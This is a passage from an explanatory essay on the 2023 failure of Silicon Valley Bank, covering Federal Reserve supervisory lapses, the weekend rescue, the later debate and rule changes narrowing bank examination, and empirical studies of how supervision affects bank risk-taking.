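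SVB's managers made the problem worse. They had bought hedges, which are contracts that pay out when interest rates rise, but removed them between March and July 2022 because they were more worried about rates falling. By one internal measure, the bank had exceeded its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the managers responded by assuming that deposits would stay longer, which lowered the reported risk but not the actual risk. Their pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no adjustment for risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*.

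Deposit insurance is hard to blame for these choices, since it covered only about 6 percent of SVB's deposits. The uninsured depositors had a strong reason to watch the bank, but most of them did nothing for a year after the losses began to grow. Professional investors did little better. On 1 March 2023, twelve share analysts rated SVB's parent a "buy", eleven a "hold" and one a "sell".

### The run

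On 8 March, SVB's parent announced that it had sold $21 billion of its other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. Silvergate, a smaller California bank, announced the same day that it was closing. SVB's customers knew one another, shared investors and talked on social media. On 9 March they withdrew $42 billion from SVB, a quarter of its deposits, and the next morning they asked for another $100 billion. By comparison, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had lost $19 billion over 16 days. California's banking regulator closed SVB on the morning of 10 March.

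Whether SVB was solvent depends on what one assumes about its depositors. Its bonds would eventually have paid out in full. If customers had stayed and accepted little interest, SVB might have recovered through its earnings. If they left, it would have to sell the bonds and lose almost all its capital. *Lender of Last Resort (2025)* describes SVB as solvent throughout, while California's regulator cited both insolvency and a shortage of cash when it closed the bank. SVB may therefore belong in the middle band that Correia and colleagues describe, where a bank's survival depends on what depositors expect of one another. But SVB was already weak before the run, because customers had been moving money into accounts that paid interest, which raised its funding costs while its bonds still paid the old low rates.

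### Why the discount window did not help

SVB had trouble borrowing from the Federal Reserve even though it held tens of billions of dollars in government-backed bonds. The Federal Reserve lends against collateral that it controls, and SVB had pledged little to it in advance. Some of SVB's bonds were at the bank that held its securities for safekeeping, and others were at a Federal Home Loan Bank, one of the cooperative lenders from which American banks often borrow. SVB could not move them in time. It had not made a test transaction at the discount window in 2022, and it had not signed up for another Federal Reserve facility that would have given it cash for its bonds.

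In November 2021, supervisors told SVB that its emergency funding plan relied on unrealistic assumptions and that it had not sufficiently tested its sources of cash. The bank had only partly fixed the plan by March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was SVB's parent company).

Banks may also avoid the discount window because, according to the Richmond Fed, they fear that borrowing there will look like a last resort and encourage a run, as borrowing from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation did in 1932. A bank that never expects to use the window has little reason to prepare for it.

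Better preparation might not have saved SVB. Its remaining bonds were worth roughly $76 billion at market prices. Even with the $21 billion from its bond sale, SVB would have had to borrow against its loans as well to cover the $142 billion that customers wanted over two days. The Federal Reserve concluded that readier access to cash would probably not have prevented the failure but could have made it more orderly. Customers might have asked for less, though, if they had known the bank could borrow enough to cover the withdrawals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve's Discount Window*, trouble getting access to the window triggered the failure but was not its underlying cause.

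*Lender of Last Resort* argues that regulatory decisions, as well as operational limits, kept SVB from getting a large enough loan. The Federal Reserve's review can't settle whether officials were partly to blame because, according to its *Preface* (2023), it does not cover events after 8 March. It therefore leaves out the hours in which officials had to decide what to lend.

### What supervisors knew

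The Federal Reserve assigns its supervisors according to a bank's size. Until 2021, SVB was grouped with regional banks that had $10 billion to $100 billion in assets, and about three examiners worked on it full time. Their managers planned the work with a model, built for small community banks, that calculated the recommended hours for each risk. For 2020, the recommendation was 2,880 hours on SVB's loans and 50 on its liquidity, meaning its ability to find cash when customers wanted it. Some examiners believed they had to accept these numbers, and one called them "a detrimental handcuff". The San Francisco Fed did spend more time on SVB than the model recommended, but its total hours on the bank fell from 7,919 in 2019 to 6,872 in 2020, as SVB's assets passed $100 billion. During the pandemic, the Federal Reserve cancelled five examinations of SVB because it considered a bank for technology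 companies to be low risk.

SVB then moved to the large-bank group. The Federal Reserve's review dates the move to February 2021, while the inspector general dates it to June, when the bank's average assets over four quarters reached $100 billion. The new team took over that summer but was not fully staffed until August 2022, when SVB had $211 billion in assets. Officials could have started sooner, because the bank's rapid growth was plain to see, but they held back partly to avoid appearing to impose large-bank standards on a bank still below the legal threshold. The Federal Reserve had raised that threshold from $50 billion in 2018, following a change in the law. The increase delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. A revenue threshold for AI developers could leave a similar gap if a company's models improved faster than its sales grew.

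The table combines the inspector general's account with the Federal Reserve's.

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Deposits came mostly from venture-backed clients and could leave at short notice | Issued a liquidity finding but rated liquidity 1, the best score |
| May 2021 | The bank was outgrowing its risk management | Rated the bank 2 overall and liquidity 1 |
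| November 2021 | Stress tests and emergency funding plans were inadequate | Issued six liquidity findings and postponed new ratings |
| May 2022 | The board, risk management and internal audit were ineffective | Issued three urgent findings |
| June 2022 | SVB had some of the largest unrealised bond losses of any bank | Put the parent company on a watch list |
| August 2022 | SVB was failing its own liquidity stress tests | Lowered the overall rating to 3 and liquidity to 2, and planned an enforcement agreement |
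| November 2022 | SVB's model predicted rising income while income was falling | Issued a finding and planned to lower the market-risk rating in 2023 |
| December 2022 | Client funds had shrunk by $49 billion since January | Sent a memo to senior officials |
| February 2023 | Unrealised losses had reached 110 percent of capital by the previous autumn | Briefed the Federal Reserve Board |
| 10 March 2023 | Customers had asked for another $100 billion | Still had the enforcement agreement in draft |

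Both accounts were written inside the Federal Reserve and with hindsight, but they are critical of the agency and agree on the main events. GAO, which is outside the Federal Reserve, similarly found that regulators had raised concerns about SVB's risks without taking adequate steps.

### The examination that never happened

Supervisors missed some things, though rarely because SVB withheld information. While SVB was still in the regional group, a single examiner might have two or three weeks to cover its interest-rate risk and bonds, and sometimes its liquidity. Examiners noticed in 2020, 2021 and 2022 that SVB was breaking its own limit on interest-rate risk. They told the bank through written advice or spoken remarks, which do not require a bank to act.

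The large-bank team considered a full review of interest-rate risk in 2022 but decided to examine governance and liquidity first. It postponed the interest-rate review until May 2023, according to the inspector general, or the third quarter, according to the Federal Reserve. Both dates fell after the bank failed in March.

SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. More than a dozen of the findings in the Federal Reserve's published list concern computer systems, data or cybersecurity. Only one, issued in November 2022, concerns interest-rate risk. The technology findings weren't trivial, since hackers can do a bank serious harm. But a bank's managers have limited attention to give their supervisors, and most of what SVB's supervisors asked for had little to do with how it failed.

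SVB's managers and supervisors also misjudged the depositors. Both seem to have assumed that clients would stay out of loyalty. One common measure of stable deposits excluded only brokered deposits and large fixed-term ones, so it counted SVB's deposits, which were mostly ordinary business accounts, as stable. When supervisors discussed new ratings in January 2023, they did not appear to consider that 94 percent of the deposits were uninsured.

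### Serious problems and satisfactory ratings

Supervisors saw other problems but underrated them. A large bank has to estimate how much cash would leave in a crisis and compare it with the cash it could raise. At the end of August 2022, SVB's own test showed a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. The bank and its supervisors called this "operational", because SVB owned enough bonds and merely lacked arrangements for turning them into cash quickly. Supervisors still rated its liquidity satisfactory, and SVB failed the following March because it could not raise cash from its bonds quickly enough.

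The Federal Reserve later judged that SVB had apparently broken a regulation and that an urgent finding would have been appropriate. In October 2022, SVB changed the assumptions in its liquidity stress test, which cut its estimated need for cash by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about the change and planned to look into it in 2023.

Examiners also treated SVB's bonds as a source of safety, writing in an August 2022 letter that its large holdings of cash and government-backed securities offset some of the risk from its rapid growth. Two months earlier, Federal Reserve analysts in Washington had warned that banks with large unrealised losses might have to sell securities at a loss if depositors left, but the examiners did not change their plans. SVB's good profits had also made its weak controls seem less pressing to them. When it failed, SVB had an overall rating of 3, which is supposed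 to describe a bank that is unlikely to fail.

### Seven months on a draft

Supervisors were slow to use their powers even when they recognised that a problem was serious. The new team considered lowering SVB's ratings in the autumn of 2021. But the previous team had rated the bank 2 only months earlier, so officials thought they needed more evidence to overturn that rating. They gave themselves six more months, and the new ratings came out in August 2022.

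The enforcement agreement took even longer. It was to be a memorandum of understanding, one of the milder measures available, and the Federal Reserve's rules created a presumption in favor of one because of SVB's poor governance rating. For more than seven months, the draft went back and forth among supervisors in San Francisco, supervisors and lawyers in Washington, and the California regulator. They also paused to consider whether to wait for the results of further examinations. In 2021, supervisors had told SVB to expect a similar agreement about its technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

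The Federal Reserve blames the delay on a process that was "too deliberative" and relied on consensus. Staff also described pressure from senior officials to reduce the burden on banks, though how much this mattered is still disputed. The agency's internal checks did not detect the delay. Officials in Washington gave San Francisco's large-bank supervision their highest grade, "Strong", for 2022 and praised the SVB team's ability. They had also taken part in the decisions about SVB, so they were partly grading their own work.

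SVB's chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, whose staff supervised his bank. Directors may not take part in supervision, and the inspector general's staff heard of no case in which he influenced it. Once a downgrade of the bank's rating was under discussion, senior officials considered removing him, but they let him stay because his departure might have revealed the confidential rating and alarmed the market.

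It is hard to say how much difference quicker action would have made. SVB had already bought most of the bonds by the end of 2021, but interest rates had barely moved, so an order to hedge the bonds that winter would have been fairly cheap. A year later the losses had already occurred, and the main remedies were to raise capital or to secure more cash. Raising capital was itself risky, since the run began the day after SVB announced that it was trying to do so.

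### The weekend rescue

When a bank fails, the FDIC normally has to choose the method that costs its insurance fund least, and it may not protect uninsured depositors if doing so would add to the fund's losses. Congress imposed this rule in 1991, along with a systemic risk exception. According to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve Board must recommend the exception. The Treasury Secretary must then consult the president and determine that following the usual rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that an exception would prevent or reduce the harm.

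Officials completed this process in about two days. On Sunday 12 March, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved exceptions that fully protected every depositor at SVB and at Signature Bank of New York, which state officials closed that day. SVB was only the 16th largest bank in the country and Signature the 29th. But the FDIC and the Federal Reserve expected more runs if uninsured depositors lost money, according to RegReport's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023).

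The Federal Reserve also announced the Bank Term Funding Program, which lent to banks for up to a year against bonds valued at face value (MUFG, *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank*, 2023). A bank with a bond that had a face value of $100 but would sell for $80 could normally have borrowed less than $80 against it at the discount window. Under the new program it could borrow $100. The Federal Reserve began to accept bonds at face value at the discount window too. This went beyond Bagehot's advice, because a loan could exceed the market value of its collateral, and a bank could still borrow if its losses at market prices had used up its capital.

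Discount window loans to banks rose from $4.6 billion on 9 March to $152.9 billion six days later, according to Brookings' *What did the Fed do after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed?* Loans under the new programme stood at $164 billion in late February 2024, shortly before it closed, according to Bank Director (2024).

Smaller banks lost deposits more slowly in the week after the two failures, and the outflow stabilised the week after that. GAO concludes that the guarantee probably helped but cannot say what would have happened without it. First Republic, which was larger than SVB, failed in early May despite the guarantee (Carpenter and Contino 2023, *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures*).

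### Who paid, and what it taught depositors

The FDIC first estimated that SVB's failure would cost the insurance fund about $20 billion, then lowered the estimate to $16.1 billion in May 2023. The law requires the FDIC to recover any loss caused by the systemic risk exception through a special charge on the banking industry. The FDIC based the charge on each bank's uninsured deposits above the first $5 billion, so large banks paid nearly all of it.

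Unlike Indiana's banks in the 1830s, the banks that paid for SVB's failure had no say in how supervisors dealt with the bank. SVB's public accounts showed its bond losses, but the other banks could not see its supervisory ratings or its 31 open findings.

SVB's owners lost money, and its parent company filed for bankruptcy a week after the bank closed, but the systemic risk exception protected all depositors from losses. Without it, if the FDIC had spread a loss of $16.1 billion evenly over the roughly $124 billion still in the bank, depositors would have lost about 13 cents on the dollar. A start-up with $10 million at SVB would have lost nearly $1.3 million and might have waited months for some of the rest.

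According to research that GAO reviewed, protecting all deposits can create moral hazard, because banks and depositors may expect another rescue. The effect on depositors may be modest, since few of SVB's depositors had been paying attention to the bank's risks. The lending programme may have distorted incentives more. It most helped the banks that had lost the most on long-term bonds, and did little for a bank that had held short-term bonds and earned less in the good years.

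The government did not promise to protect uninsured deposits in future bank failures. Each exception to the insurance limit needs its own votes and its own finding of danger to the economy, so a company with $10 million at a mid-sized bank has to guess whether officials would consider that bank important enough. If it has doubts, the safest choice is still to withdraw its money before others do. Large depositors therefore have some reason to be careless in quiet times and to run when there is trouble, much as SVB's did.

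### Credit Suisse

Nine days after SVB closed, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank. Clients had been withdrawing their money since the previous autumn, after years of scandals and losses at the bank. Its supervisor, FINMA, had noticed the problems. In a review of its own work published in December 2023, FINMA counted 108 on-site inspections of Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022. These led to 382 demands for action, 113 of which FINMA classed as high or critical risks. It had also brought formal proceedings against the bank and required it to hold extra capital and cash. FINMA said that the bank's managers had repeatedly failed to carry out the changes it demanded, and it asked for stronger powers, including the power to fine banks, which it had never had.

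## The dispute over bank examination after Silicon Valley Bank

Almost everyone agreed that supervisors had failed at SVB. When Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former governor of the Federal Reserve, asked a former senior supervisor what had gone wrong, the supervisor answered, "Everything." People agreed much less about what to change.

### Two readings of the same record

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the Fed's review of the failure. He concluded that supervisors had been too slow to recognise the bank's problems and too reluctant to force it to fix them. His best evidence is that supervisors took nine months to lower SVB's ratings after finding serious weaknesses in its plans for raising cash, and that their enforcement agreement was still a draft when the bank closed.

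Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's old post, thinks supervisors focused too much on the wrong things. In a June 2025 speech that Tarullo cites, she said they should concentrate on material financial harm and pay less attention to "processes" and "documentation". SVB's record also supports her view, since only one of the published findings about the bank concerned interest-rate risk. Tarullo strongly disagrees with Bowman's policies, but he too concludes that supervisors looked almost exclusively at how SVB managed its liquidity risk and hardly at how much cash it could raise.

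Both diagnoses can be right, because an examiner can pursue the wrong problem and also pursue it slowly. But they lead to different advice when a bank is badly run and still profitable. SVB had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed. A supervisor who agreed with Barr would treat that vacancy as a reason to act before any losses appeared, while one who agreed with Bowman would first ask what damage it was likely to do to the bank's finances.

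### What supervision is for

Tarullo thinks the agencies have never settled what supervision should achieve. In the 1960s banks faced few detailed rules, so supervisors effectively decided how much risk the country would accept in exchange for more lending. The first binding capital rule came in 1985, and the rules now fill half a dozen volumes. If the rules already determine how safe banks should be, it is unclear what more a supervisor should demand from a bank that obeys them, as SVB mostly did.

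Tarullo's answer starts from the fact that nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly, the way an environmental agency can measure the smoke from a factory. Regulators set capital requirements instead, and a bank can meet these while taking more risk than the regulators expected.

An early international rule did not require banks to hold capital against promises to lend that lasted a year or less. For longer promises, half the amount counted. With a capital requirement of 8 percent, a bank that promised a company $100 million for 366 days needed $4 million of capital, while one that promised it for 364 days needed none. Banks responded by offering credit lines that lasted just under a year. Supervisors in New York saw this practice, which was not visible to the public.

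Tarullo therefore proposes that supervisors keep banks as safe as the rules were meant to make them. This would have given supervisors good reason to intervene at SVB, where an accounting option kept billions of dollars of bond losses out of the bank's official capital. The proposal would also restrain supervisors, who should not informally raise a capital requirement, dictate how a bank organises its risk management, or discourage legal business that does not threaten the bank's safety. Where no rule applies, they would still have to decide for themselves how much risk is too much.

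### Why supervision keeps failing

Tarullo doubts that supervisors can do this reliably, even under leaders who want them to. One reason is that complaints come mostly from banks, which know when an examiner asks for too much. Outsiders seldom know when an examiner asks for too little. In January 2006 the agencies proposed guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial property. Bankers objected, and so did members of Congress from both parties, who said it would hurt economic growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many of them after heavy losses on such loans.

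Bank examination has also become harder. The combined assets of the five largest bank holding companies, adjusted for inflation, more than tripled between 1999 and 2024, while the number of examiners at the OCC grew by about 27 percent.

Leaders who take supervision seriously can make it worse by adding to the list of risks that examiners must check. An examiner who works through the list is safe from criticism, but one who neglects it to pursue another worry may be reprimanded. If senior officials dismiss the worry, the bank may also stop taking that examiner seriously. Supervisors have told Tarullo that a bank failure seems remote to them, while the damage to their careers would be immediate.

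The same list encourages examiners to issue findings about minor matters to show that they have covered every item. This could explain why supervisors irritated SVB with dozens of demands but missed the importance of its bonds.

Tarullo rejects several possible remedies. Replacing supervision with much higher capital requirements would reduce lending or push it towards less regulated firms. Paying examiners according to the market price of a bank's shares and debt would not help much, because investors can't see the problems that examiners are supposed to find. The Federal Reserve's programme for the eight American banks it considers most important to the global financial system looks more promising. It brings in economists and market specialists, and lets supervisors raise half-formed concerns. But extending it to thousands of other banks would take too many skilled people.

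In the short run, Tarullo sees some value in deadlines for senior officials to decide when an examiner wants to take stronger action. More ambitiously, he proposes that the agencies build an AI model to search confidential and public information for signs of trouble. Examiners would have to investigate each warning and record their conclusions, and their superiors would have to record whether they agreed. Career concerns would not affect the model, so it could flag problems that nobody was already looking for. Tarullo admits that this idea is speculative. A simpler model at the Federal Reserve had already pointed to a possible liquidity problem at SVB, but nobody followed it up, so a record of who dismissed a warning might be more useful than the warning.

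### Fewer supervisors and easier ratings

The agencies have since acted on Bowman's view. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30 percent. The next month, the Fed changed its ratings for large bank holding companies so that a company can count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are deficient, provided its capital and liquidity are satisfactory. SVB's parent might have qualified in August 2022, when supervisors rated its governance poorly but still considered its liquidity satisfactory.

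In April 2026 the Federal Reserve issued new operating principles for its supervisors, which require specific approval for any examination that compares a practice across several banks. In 2014 such comparisons took up about half the time of the New York Fed's teams. Tarullo accepts that some limit is justified if supervisors were using the comparisons to impose specific procedures on banks. But comparisons can also reveal that one bank is doing something unusual, such as relying on uninsured deposits for almost all of its funding.

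The revision of the CAMELS ratings was proposed on 19 May 2026, and the agencies' coordinating council completed it in December. Like the other changes, it shifts attention towards financial risks.

### What an examiner may now criticise

The OCC and the FDIC made the most detailed change on 27 August 2026, when they issued the rule *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). The rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention and unsafe* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join it but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices* (2026).

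The rule sets one test for an "unsafe or unsound practice", which can justify a formal order, and another for an ordinary supervisory finding. Anything less serious is an "observation".

| | Unsafe or unsound practice | Supervisory finding | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank has done | Departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation | The same, or broken a banking law | Shown a weakness too minor for a finding |
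| Harm if it continues | Material harm is likely | Material harm "could reasonably be expected" under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions | No test |
| What can follow | A formal order, some fines or the loss of deposit insurance | The bank must correct the problem | The bank may do nothing |

The harm must be to the bank's financial condition, or there must be a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Imprudent conduct that has already caused material financial harm also qualifies. The text of the rule does not require financial harm when a bank has broken a banking law, but the agencies intend to issue findings only for substantive violations, such as repeated ones or self-dealing by insiders.

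The rule defines harm to financial condition as losses or other damage to a bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. These are all the components of the CAMELS rating except management. An examiner who thinks a bank is badly managed must therefore explain how this could harm one of the other five components, or identify a law that the bank has broken.

The standard for an unsafe practice is also higher than the one many courts have used. In 1966 John Horne, who chaired the agency that supervised savings and loans, told Congress that the phrase covered imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. Under the new rule, material harm must be likely. Some banks and other commenters wanted "likely" to mean a probability of at least 51 percent. The agencies refused to set a number or a time limit, saying that nobody can predict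 a bank's future so precisely. Examiners will still use their judgment, but must base it on "objective facts and sound reasoning".

Examiners have less power to make a bank act on an observation. If the bank ignores it over several examinations, the examiner can't turn it into a finding for that reason alone, or ask the bank for a plan to address it. Observations can still affect a bank's ratings.

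The agencies expect more from large and risky banks than from small, simple ones. Harm to a large and risky bank can be smaller relative to the bank's size and still count as material. The agencies dropped a plan to apply the materiality test to individual bankers. One employee can rarely do material harm to a huge bank, so under that plan a loan officer there might have escaped punishment for misconduct that would have brought a penalty at a small bank.

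### How the new tests would have worked before

The OCC and the FDIC argue that supervisors could have caught SVB's problems under their new standard. They say that throughout 2022 supervisors could have considered a large rise in interest rates reasonably foreseeable and issued a finding about the bank's vulnerability to it. The rule would also cover a bank that had not arranged emergency funding, even if its finances were otherwise sound, because a run could then cause a loss to the insurance fund.

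This is a fair reading of the rule, but SVB's supervisors already had the authority to issue such findings. They did issue findings about emergency funding, but failed to make the bank act on them quickly. The agencies' example also starts late, since the best time to order SVB to hedge its bonds was before rates rose. Whether an examiner could have met the test in 2021 depends on how much evidence of an imminent rate rise senior officials would have wanted.

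The new standard might have made other findings harder to issue. In May 2022 supervisors told SVB that its board, risk management and internal audit were ineffective. Under the new standard, they would have to connect those weaknesses to a foreseeable financial loss. They could probably have done so at SVB, where managers had responded to bad results by changing the assumptions in their models. The connection would be harder to make at a badly run bank that had not yet done anything so obvious.

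Wells Fargo is a harder case for the new approach. In March 2010 examiners told the bank to build a better system for managing complaints. Under the new rule, they could have done so only if they had found an actual violation of a banking law or reasonably expected material financial harm. Few people in 2010 would have predicted that pressure on branch employees would lead to a limit on the whole bank's growth. The agencies also cannot use these findings to enforce federal consumer financial laws at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is mainly responsible for enforcing those laws there.

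### The case for narrower examination

The argument for narrowing examination is that bank managers have limited attention. Managers with 31 open findings may spend most of their time on the easiest ones to fix. If examiners raise fewer issues, the bank is more likely to take the important ones seriously. In *An Update on Reforms to the Regulatory Toolkit* (2026), FDIC chairman Travis Hill told bankers that the result would be "not lenient supervision" but supervision focused on what matters. The FDIC has begun reviewing its outstanding criticisms of banks to see whether they fit the new approach.

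Narrower examination should also be cheaper. The OCC expects the rule to save its 986 banks more than $100 million a year in total. Some banks hire consultants to respond to findings, and the top firms charge between $300 and $1,200 an hour. The OCC acknowledges that a narrower standard could delay the discovery of problems and, in extreme cases, contribute to a failure, but it considers this unlikely. At $100 million a year, it would take about 160 years of savings to offset one additional failure as costly to the insurance fund as SVB's. But if better-focused examiners prevented one such failure, the benefit would be far larger than the savings on consultants.

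The rule could also make supervision more consistent. When the OCC adopted the rule, it published its internal manual on supervisory findings for the first time, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency for Supervisory and Enforcement* (2026). A bank that thinks a finding is trivial can now cite a published test in its appeal. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that sees merit in the rule, worries that examiners may carry on as before unless the agencies' culture changes.

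Critics who wrote to the agencies made the opposite complaint. They argued that it is often too late to prevent material harm once it is likely, and that weak procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this did not match their experience, and that a finding requires a lower probability of harm than a formal order does.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the regulators in October 2026 to scrap the new policies. She warned that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Examiners can still address some of these risks under the rule. The agencies had said in August that weak computer security could justify action if an attack was likely to do a bank material financial harm, and gave unsupported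 operating systems as an example. But security flaws are hard to fit into a test based on financial losses, because a serious flaw may cost a bank nothing until somebody exploits it.

The case for narrower examination would be more convincing if the agencies were moving examiners from paperwork to financial risks. Some of that may be happening, and the FDIC says it is overhauling its training. But the Federal Reserve is also cutting staff, and in September 2026 the Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, said he was limiting how many days examiners can spend at a bank, as Sanneh reported in *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (2026). A clearer test would not have given SVB's examiners more time, and they sometimes had only two or three weeks to cover its bonds and interest-rate risk.

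### What the agencies can change without Congress

None of these changes needed a vote in Congress. The OCC and the FDIC published a draft of their rule and considered 36 comments before adopting it, but the Federal Reserve could change its operating principles with a memo. Tarullo describes this sort of change as a possible "stealth deregulation". The capital rules may look as strict as before while supervisors do less to stop banks from getting around them. Outsiders can't easily tell how far this has gone. For example, officials say they will pay less attention to process, but it is unclear whether process includes checking the models some banks use to calculate how much capital they need.

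Congress still requires the agencies to examine banks regularly and to take certain steps when a bank's capital falls too low. But the law does not specify how many examiners visit, how long they stay or how hard they press the bank. Deposit insurance is much more secure, because depositors remain insured up to $250,000 however the agencies change examination, and only Congress can lower that limit.

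Government support for banks could even grow while examination shrinks. Large banks must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Hill has suggested letting them count some of what they could borrow from the Federal Reserve towards this requirement. This would encourage banks to prepare to borrow, which SVB had not done. It would also make them more dependent on federal lending while federal supervisors are examining them less.

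Tarullo suggests that Congress gave the agencies wide powers, their own funding and some independence from the president so that they could stay strict after people had forgotten the last crisis. That independence weakened in June 2026, when the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Slaughter* struck down limits on the president's power to dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission. Tarullo expects the same reasoning to apply to the FDIC, though the Court treated the Federal Reserve as an exception. The Comptroller never had such protection. The president's appointees had already begun to narrow supervision before the ruling.

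A law that gave AI developers a permanent benefit in return for inspection, but left the inspections to an agency's discretion, would have the same weakness, because developers could keep the benefit long after inspectors stopped asking difficult questions.

A later administration could reverse most of the changes in the same way, but it could not immediately replace the experienced supervisors who have left. The FDIC likewise needed years to catch up on its examinations after the Second World War.

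## Studies of what bank examination changes

Both sides in the dispute over bank examination use failed banks as evidence. If an examiner's confidential warning persuades a bank to stop lending to speculators and the bank survives, the public sees neither the warning nor a failure. Counting prevented failures therefore requires estimating what the same bank would have done with less examination.

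Comparing heavily and lightly examined banks makes examination appear to cause failures, because examiners visit troubled banks more often. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) reports that American banks had an on-site examination every 415 days on average between 2000 and 2023, but banks in their last year before failure had one every 177 days. A bad economy can also distort the comparison by making banks riskier while reducing supervision, as Manela (2018) points out. Economists have therefore looked for cases in which some banks received more or stricter examination than others for reasons unrelated to their condition.

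### An office that lost its supervisors

In September 1983, during the savings and loan (S&L) crisis, the Federal Home Loan Bank that supervised S&Ls in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Texas had wanted the move since the 1950s and got it once the Arkansas delegation in Congress lost influence. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned rather than relocate. Only two field supervisors remained for almost 500 S&Ls. Examinations became less frequent, and most lasted less than a day.

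Federally chartered S&Ls followed the same rules everywhere, so Kandrac and Schlusche could compare about 170 of them in this district with those in the rest of the country, before and after the move. They measured risk by the share of assets in commercial property, development loans and subsidiaries that did business the S&Ls themselves were not allowed to do. After the move, that share rose by about 3.5 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere, after controlling for local economic conditions and each S&L's finances. By the end of 1985, the gap exceeded 7 points.

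The district's S&Ls also grew by 15 to 21 percent more than others. Their reported capital looked slightly better, but only because they counted more goodwill and similar items. Without these, their capital fell by about 1 percent of assets relative to other S&Ls, when the industry average was less than 1 percent.

The Texas oil and property boom does not seem to explain the results, since leaving out Texas hardly changed them. S&Ls in Arkansas, which had little oil, also took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri. Commercial banks in the district, which had other supervisors, showed no similar increase in risk. In early 1986 the other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week inspection campaign, and the increase in risk stopped.

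Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse caused about 24 additional failures, at a cost of $5.4 billion. This is the study's least certain estimate. They measured how strongly risky assets and weak capital predicted failure in other districts, then applied the result to the extra risk in the affected district. The case was also extreme, since supervision almost disappeared for two years just after Congress had given S&Ls new ways to take risks. A 30 percent staff cut like the one reported at the Federal Reserve might have a much smaller effect.

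*Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* examines a milder change, in which an American bank regulator closed some of its field offices. It reports that banks supervised by those offices then paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks nearby. The effect was stronger when the closure lengthened the drive between the bank and its supervisor, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017). Local supervisors may be more prone to capture, but here the loss of information that doesn't appear in financial statements seems to have mattered more.

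### Extra hours for the largest banks in a district

Few banks ever lose their supervisors altogether. More often, the question is whether a bank behaves differently when supervisors spend somewhat more time on it. Each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts has its own supervisory staff, who concentrate on the district's largest banks. A bank with $20 billion in assets might rank fourth in one district and twelfth in another. According to Liberty Street Economics, the five largest banking companies in a district get 15 to 50 percent more supervisory hours than companies of similar size outside the top five.

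Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, matched American banks that received more attention from supervisors with similar banks that received less. The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, and they suffered less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less, which is evidence against the claim that closer supervision necessarily reduces growth or profits.

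The weakness is that a bank's rank is not random. The fourth-largest bank in a district may have a stronger local reputation than its match elsewhere, or differ in some other way that is not in the data. The number of hours is also a poor measure of what supervisors did in that time.

### What inspectors find in the loan files

Two European studies show more directly how an inspection changes lending. A bank can avoid admitting a loss by lending a failing firm enough to keep up its payments, which makes the loan look sound until someone reads the file.

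The Bank of Italy inspects some of the country's small mutual banks each year without warning. It draws up a list of eligible banks, and an unpublished algorithm selects which of them to inspect. Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2019), in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, treat this selection as close to random and compare the inspected banks with the other eligible ones. In the first quarter after an inspection, banks increased the amount of loans they classed as bad by about 3.6 percent. Their total lending shrank by about 2.3 percent and took seven quarters to recover.

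Inspected banks cut credit only to weak firms and lent more to healthier ones. They also hired more staff for their control units, and their board members became more likely to leave. In provinces where inspected banks did more of the lending, employment fell at first as weak firms closed, then rose after two years.

The researchers knew the algorithm's ranking only for the banks it had selected, so they could not fully check whether the unselected banks were comparable. Their main definition of a weak firm is also partly circular, because it covers firms whose loans an inspected bank reclassified as bad soon after the inspection, and a bank would naturally lend less to such firms. They checked the result against other measures of firm quality, which makes this less of a worry.

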